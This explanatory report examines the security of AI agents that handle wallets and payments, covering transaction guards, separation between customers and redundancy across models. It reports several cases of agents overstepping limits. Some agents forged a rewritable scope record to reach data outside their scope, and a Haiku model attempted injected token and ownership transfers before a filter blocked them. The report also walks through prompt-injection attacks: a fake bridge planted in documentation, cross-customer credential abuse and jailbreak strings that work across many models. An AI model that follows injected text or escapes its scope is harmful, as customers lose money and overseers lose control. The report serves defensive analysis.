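In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker acted between the check and the execution. Simulation and the solver alone missed all 50, and the approved list missed 40. With the full guard, attackers gained nothing. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions, and the other ten ran normally because an attacker who had read the conditions found no profitable trade within them. The last result depends on the size of the trades and the markets, and in general such an attacker could take up to about 1% of the amount that should arrive.

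The guard failed nine times, always against a series of 20 to 30 swaps that each lost about 1.8%. Every swap obeyed the rules, and only the session budget stopped the attacker, who took between $4,530 and $4,760 each time. A $5,000 budget would not protect the $2,000 accounts in the earlier example. A smaller budget, like any cap on single accounts, would not limit the total loss across the service.

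### Two models and a fake bridge

Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a language model operated the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fraudulent exchange. Neither paid a fake fee, although Haiku abandoned the whole task to avoid it. Opus refused to claim a malicious token giveaway or transfer ownership of a vault. By its own account, Haiku tried both, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the attempts before they reached the guard.

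The attacker placed a fake bridge in the documentation that the agents read, and both models proposed a deposit to it. A bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The guard and the approved list both blocked the deposit. Ghosh also gave five scripted versions of it to a language model acting as a judge. The deposit looked exactly like one to a genuine bridge, and the judge allowed all five, even when given the simulated result.

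The live test of the guard therefore consists of two harmful proposals, both for the same bridge. The guard refused because money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back, not because it recognised a fraud. Ghosh says it would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason. The approved list refused because it did not contain the bridge's address. An owner who wanted to use bridges would have to approve them in advance, and the protection would then depend on approving only genuine ones.

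The agents also knew they were working on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. The exchanges were simplified and the reference prices were fixed. Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions change between check and execution, so it's hard to say how much the extra conditions would save in practice. The conditions also don't cover messages signed outside the blockchain, some of which can authorise another person to take money.

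### Keeping one user's session from another's account

How many wallets a corrupted session can reach depends on the session's credentials, not on the guard on each wallet. In many services, the agent names a customer in each request, and the server checks that the agent's credential covers that customer. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one credential covers many customers, an injected instruction can name any of them and the check will pass. This attack succeeds even when the permission system works as designed.

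One remedy is to remove the customer's name from the model's request. The server takes the name from a signed credential, and the database or a module in front of it applies it to every query, so the model cannot request anyone else's records. Baig and colleagues tested this design and the ordinary one, in which the request names the customer, with eight model configurations. In 41 trials of the ordinary design with a plausible pretext, agents made 26 requests outside their proper scope, and the server granted all 26. With the name removed, agents could not make such requests. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent got around this restriction by forging a record of its scope that it could rewrite, so that record needs cryptographic protection too.

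These tests only involved reading data, and no money moved. A signer could work the same way, though, by signing only for the account named in the session's credential and ignoring any account the agent names.

Memory needs a similar boundary. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the memory service Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and filters each search by user. This works as long as every route to the data applies the filter. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, and found that requesting a record by its identifier could cross a boundary within a customer's organisation. The developers have since fixed this flaw. Information can also leak without an attacker. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which information passed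 between users during ordinary use.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) goes further by giving each user a separate context, memory and set of tool results. Existing agents may have much less isolation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation even between successive tasks in the agents it studied, whose tools all shared one context.

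### One compromise in two designs

Suppose a thief opens an account at the service with 100,000 customers and $200 million, then gets their agent to pay the thief from every account it can reach. In a fully shared design, the agent's credential covers all customers, and the signer accepts whichever account the agent names. If nothing else limits payments, the thief can try to take all $200 million in one conversation. In a separated design, the thief gains nothing, because the session can spend only from the thief's own account and any false memory it creates stays in the thief's store.

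The thief could instead put the instruction in a news feed that every agent reads. Each agent would then pay from its own customer's account, so separating users would not stop the theft. At the 43% success rate used earlier, about $86 million would be lost under either design.

| What the attacker corrupts | Accounts at risk in a shared design | Accounts at risk in a separated design |
|---|---|---|
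| One customer's session | All | One |
| One stored memory | All whose sessions retrieve it | One |
| One session's credential | All | One |
| A news item or price feed | All that read it | All that read it |
| Model weights or system prompt | All | All |
| The relay that carries model calls | All | All |
| The policy engine, signer or their updates | All | All |
| The system that issues credentials | All | All |

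Separate wallets can also depend on the same small piece of code. Halborn describes an add-on called SquidRouterModule, which authenticated messages with a fixed string that anyone could read in its source code. A thief used the string to take about $3.2 million from 86 wallets that had installed the add-on.

Shared services can defeat isolation that seems complete. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents were working in separate sandboxes with restricted internet access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that they all used one service for downloading software packages. They left messages for each other there and used it to send requests to the internet. A shared cache or job queue might create similar routes in an agent service. Running a separate copy of every component for each customer would close these routes, but the copies would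 still contain the same code and the same model.

### What the separations cost

Ghosh's guard took a median of 0.16 seconds per decision on a local test network, a delay few customers would notice. It also raised the typical network fee by 46%. With ether at $2,500 and moderate fees, the increase is about $1 per transaction, or roughly $100,000 a day for a service making 100,000 transactions daily. The increase is about $3 per transaction when the network is busy and much lower on cheaper networks.

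Blocked transactions may be the greater drawback. In five longer sessions, the guard blocked 13 legitimate transactions out of 200, nine of them because ordinary trading fees had used up the session's loss budget. When market prices drifted away from the guard's reference prices, only 155 of 200 transactions went through.

Separating users can also slow a service down. On a large production database, Baig and colleagues found that one way of writing the customer filter made queries 57 times slower than another. A different query removed most of the slowdown, but only where the database had a suitable index. According to the Ethereum forum proposal, running code in a sealed compartment to protect keys may slow it down, and giving every holder of a key share its own copy of the agent adds further overhead.

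Keeping users completely separate also prevents their agents from learning from each other. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that pools useful experience from all users while keeping their preferences private. An agent could then avoid an exchange where another customer's trade had failed. However, an attacker could plant a false lesson in the shared pool.

### Who has tested them

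For most of these designs, the only published tests come from the people who built them. Ghosh wrote both the guard and the scenarios used to test it. He released the code, and he fixed a flaw that an independent audit found in his first draft, which let a token's owner divert part of a payment unnoticed. Repeating the tests gave identical results, but on the same scenarios. Baig and colleagues also tested their own system. The production version used the weaker of their two forms of enforcement, in which a query that bypasses the filtering module can reach every customer's data. MemClaw's developers ran its tests, and the description of MetaMask's wallet comes from MetaMask itself.

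Outsiders have tested two of the protections in this section on live systems. Researchers found a way around the spending limit on Circle's wallets, and a thief defeated THORChain's split keys after several audits had missed the weakness. These two failures don't show that the other designs are equally weak, since people rarely publish failed attacks. But neither test measured how many customers lose money when an attacker corrupts one session or the shared model in a service with many funded accounts.

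## Redundancy: whether a second model or signer fails separately

Keeping customers' sessions apart doesn't help when every agent runs on the same model and reads the same malicious text. A service can add a second model in three ways:

- Split: some customers' agents run on one model and the rest on another.
- Approval: one model proposes each transaction, and a second must approve it before the signer signs.
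- Standby: a second model takes over when the first is unavailable.

Splitting accounts among several models reduces the number that an attack on one model can reach. Requiring approval from a second model or signer reduces the chance that a bad transfer goes through. A standby model keeps the service running during an outage but provides neither protection. It may help a thief, who could overload the main model to make the service switch to a weaker one.

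Robinhood's customers are already roughly split among several models, because they choose which one to use. If two signers must agree, the second works like an approval step. But both signers may run the same faulty code, as the machines holding THORChain's key shares did.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a service has two checks, and each misses 1% of bad transfers. If their misses are independent, 1% of 1% of bad transfers get past both, or 100 in a million.

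Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both checks, such as a type of fraud missing from both models' training data. Each check still misses 10,000 of the million transfers, but this cause makes both miss the same 1,000. Each check's other 9,000 misses are independent, and about 81 of them coincide by chance. In total, about 1,081 transfers (0.11%) get through, about eleven times as many as before.

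If each check misses a fraction p of bad transactions, and a fraction β of those misses have a common cause, then both checks miss βp + ((1 − β)p)² of bad transactions. The first term is usually much larger. For example, if p is 1% and β is 10%, both checks miss 1,081 of every million bad transactions, 1,000 through the common cause and 81 by coincidence. A third check with the same weakness would cut the 81 to about one, but the 1,000 shared misses would remain.

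Two checks can fail together even if they have no component in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI models that write and test software, gives a formula for this. Let b be the chance that the first model makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that the second fails to notice it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that an error gets past both is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

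The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the cases that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and both checks always catch them, while each check misses 10% of the remaining, harder attacks. Each check then misses 1% of all attacks. If their misses on the hard attacks are independent, both miss 1% of those, so a thief who sends only hard attacks gets 1% of them through. Across all attacks, both checks miss 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

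The table applies the same numbers to the service with 100,000 accounts. A thief puts one text where all the agents will read it. The text has a 1% chance of fooling any given model, and a tenth of that chance comes from a weakness that both models share. If it fools a model, it fools every copy of that model.

| Design | Chance that any account loses money | Chance that all accounts do | Average number of accounts |
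|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Customers split equally between two models | 1.9% | 0.11% | 1,000 |
| One model proposes, the other approves | 0.11% | 0.11% | about 108 |
| One model with a standby | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |

Splitting makes a total loss much rarer but doesn't change the average loss. Approval cuts the average loss by about 90%, but the rare successful attack still affects everybody. If the thief can force the service to switch models, the figures for the standby design rise to 1.9% and about 1,900 accounts.

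A determined thief will try more than one text. If the thief tries 1,000 different texts, and each attempt's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets past both models is 66%. If the two models also failed independently of each other, the chance would be about 10%.

A second check also stops some honest transfers. If two checks fail independently and each wrongly refuses 1% of 100,000 honest transfers a day, requiring both to approve would stop almost 2,000 a day instead of 1,000. If the service instead followed the majority of three such models, it would stop only about 30 a day, but it would let through 0.03% of bad transfers, three times as many as when two models must both approve.

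### Separately written programs

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method relies on the teams making mistakes independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

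Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked without communicating, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Several versions often failed on the same input, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the versions failed independently with 99% confidence. Supporters of using separately written versions for redundancy disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said critics had misdescribed their work. The experiment's original conclusion covered only the one program they tested.

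Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. This produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-input test, two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

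Much of the overlap came from one geometry error. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this error, and it appeared in all three languages. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

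Even so, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this improvement probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on at least one input. Voting therefore works well only against mistakes that the programs don't share.

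This is the experiment most like a service that uses two separately written policy engines or signers. Suppose the specification for both says that a customer may spend $100 "a day". If both programmers reset the counter at midnight instead of counting the previous 24 hours, both engines will have the same loophole. A clearer specification would prevent this with less work than adding a third engine.

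Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement independent failures would have given. The share was only 24% when all five solutions came from one model.

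Changing the prompt barely changed which tests a program failed. An operator who uses the same model with one prompt to trade and another to look for fraud may therefore get little independence. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones, which is discouraging for security because thieves look for unusual inputs.

### Mistakes that different models share

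In most checks in an agent service, a model would decide directly, without writing a program first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, pairs of models from a group of 349 agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

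Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't serve as β in the formula above. Because a model reviewing a payment can only approve or reject it, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for the service is how often both are wrong at once.

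*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 study, found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Even if each model had independently missed 70% of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would be well below one. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, and the models are now old.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, created a measure of how much more two models' mistakes overlap than their accuracy would predict. They compared more than 100 models with public weights and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also found that a model judging others gives higher scores to those that resemble it. The judges that Kim and colleagues tested overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would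 have given themselves. A model that approves another's payments could likewise accept mistakes it would have made itself.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They used a different task and measure, so both results may be right. An operator can't assume that the two best models will make either a good or a bad pair.

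A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. However, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A correct minority is more useful in a payment check than in an exam, because the service can block a payment whenever one model objects. But with 15 models that could each object, it would probably block a great many honest payments too.

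The training data can explain some shared mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that several accurate models trained on one dataset can all fail on a rare case missing from the data. Suppose a new kind of fraud makes up one in 10,000 transactions, and a service trains its fraud checkers on 10,000 past transactions. The chance that the data contain no example of this fraud is 37%. Training ten checkers on those transactions doesn't reduce this chance, but doubling the data reduces it to 14%. If the data contain examples and a checker fails only because of random choices made during training, retraining can help.

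All these studies measured ordinary mistakes made when nobody was trying to make the models fail, so they provide little evidence of how often one attack would succeed against two models.

### Attacks that work on several models

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) measures shared weaknesses by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models, the count can range from one, which means the group is no safer than a single model, to eight, which means each model needs its own attack.

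The attacks were strings of text added to a harmful request to make a model comply. The researchers looked for one string that worked on as many models as possible, then repeated the search on the remaining models. Because this method can miss smaller sets of strings, it may overestimate how many a thief would need.

Eight models from five developers needed 5.4 attacks on average. Training all eight on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average to 4.1, and further training on answers from a Claude Opus model lowered it to 3.8. For a less varied group of six models, the same two rounds of training lowered the average from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

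Many developers train their models on answers from a few leading models, so models with different names can acquire the same weaknesses. Testing each model separately may not reveal that they share them. In a group of small models, the number of attacks needed to break most of the group fell by 15%, while the models' average resistance when attacked individually fell by only 5.3%.

For a service that splits its customers among eight models, the original figure of 5.4 is fairly good news, because a thief would need several texts to reach everybody and the operator would have a chance to notice the first. But if the thief can put five texts in the same news feed, the operator may have very little time. The figures are less useful for approval by two models, because the thief needs a text that fools that particular pair, and an average for eight models doesn't give the odds for any two.

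Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured something close to the threat facing an agent service, but their numbers may not carry over to prompt injection against commercial models. They had direct access to the models' weights, which makes attacks easier to find, and they tested for harmful answers rather than payments.

### Models that trade alike

In September 2026, Ross, So and colleagues tested how seven models trade (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026). They gave the models 64 market situations, varying the price, recent trends and analysts' opinions. Any sensible trader buys a share priced below its true value, so they removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and true value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

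Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability behaved more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues report that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from one company. Averaging decisions across models, however many, could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's unexplained behaviour.

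The finding about companies rests on very little data. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. A sample that small could easily miss an effect of sharing a company. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so the evidence for the effect of ability is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

The researchers then let models trade with each other in a simulated market. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders increased. In another test, every AI trader received eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as it was with only random traders.

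This is a small version of the poisoned news feed discussed earlier, except that the agents made bad trades instead of sending money to a thief. An attacker who placed the comments could have bought at the artificially low price. But each simulated market used only one family of AI models, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of families would have resisted the false comments better.

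### Whether an imperfect second check is worth having

A second check can still help when it shares a weakness with the first. In the first example, two such checks together missed 0.11% of bad transfers, which is eleven times the rate for independent checks but about a ninth of the rate for one check alone. A pair can even miss fewer bad transfers than independent checks would if each check catches what the other misses. For example, if one check misses only fake invoices and the other misses only fake exchanges, the pair would catch both.

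A crude spending rule can be a better second check on a good model than another good model, if the rule fails for different reasons. Suppose a model misses 1% of bad transfers, and a fixed rule misses 20% of the bad transfers the model approves, whatever made the model approve them. Together they miss 0.2%. Two models that each miss 1% will together miss more than that if more than about a fifth of their misses have a common cause.

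Ghanem makes a similar argument for software. A tool that applies fixed rules has not learned from the same text as a language model, so it doesn't inherit the model's blind spots, but it finds only the faults its developers thought of. For an agent service, a limit on payment size will stop a $2,000 transfer whatever reason the thief gives, but it cannot detect that a small payment is for a fake invoice.

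Ghosh's test of a wallet guard provides a little direct evidence. The judge model accepted the same fake bridge that had fooled the two trading models, while the fixed rules blocked it. This result covers only one kind of fraud.

People may also notice what models miss. Ghanem cites an experiment in which small changes to images reliably fooled computer programs but affected people much less, and only when they had very little time to look. He doesn't test human approval of payments, and other studies he cites are less encouraging. Programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet felt more confident about it. Both experts and novices became less watchful when a machine was usually right.

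A second model or a person may accept the first model's reasoning after reading its explanation, so the way a service asks for approval matters. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging separately, as one of six ways in which groups of agents can fail. Ghanem recommends having people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's.

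A service can go further and hide the untrusted text from the second model, showing it only the customer's original request and the proposed transaction. An instruction hidden in a news article would then have no direct way to reach the second model, even if both models were equally easy to fool. But the second model would also lack the news that might justify an honest trade, so this check would work better for requests like "pay my electricity bill" than for "buy whatever looks promising".

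An operator can measure whether two checks fail separately. Ghanem's proposed test compares how often the second check misses the first model's errors with how often it misses other errors. In the example with a common cause, the second check misses 1% of all bad transfers but about 11% of those that got past the first. This elevenfold difference would indicate that the two checks are not independent. The operator would have to repeat the test after every model update.

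Proving that a pair of checks is very safe is much harder. To be 95% confident that the two together miss less than 0.01% of attacks, an operator would need to run about 30,000 test attacks without one getting through. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. Testing for theft is even harder, because a new kind of attack may not resemble any of the 30,000.

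### What financial authorities require

A service that uses two models may still depend on one company if both models come from the same vendor or run in the same data centre. Financial authorities have discussed this kind of dependence mainly as a cause of outages and of many firms making the same mistake.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned about reliance on a small number of AI providers and said that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a report on how authorities could monitor firms' use of AI and their dependence on a few suppliers. Neither publication created binding rules.

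In December 2025, advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. This concern is closer to the trading experiment than to theft.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms including banks, brokers and authorised crypto firms. Before a firm buys technology services for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier. It must also have a plan for leaving that supplier. European supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but no company whose main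 business is developing AI models.

Like a standby model, an exit plan helps a service survive the loss of a supplier but doesn't stop a bad transfer. The Act also has general rules on security, testing and incident reporting, which would probably apply to a large theft through a hijacked agent at a covered firm. It doesn't specifically require a second model to approve payments, different models for different customers or a fleet-wide limit, and it doesn't guarantee refunds. A software company that supplies an agent but isn't a regulated financial firm may have none of these duties directly.
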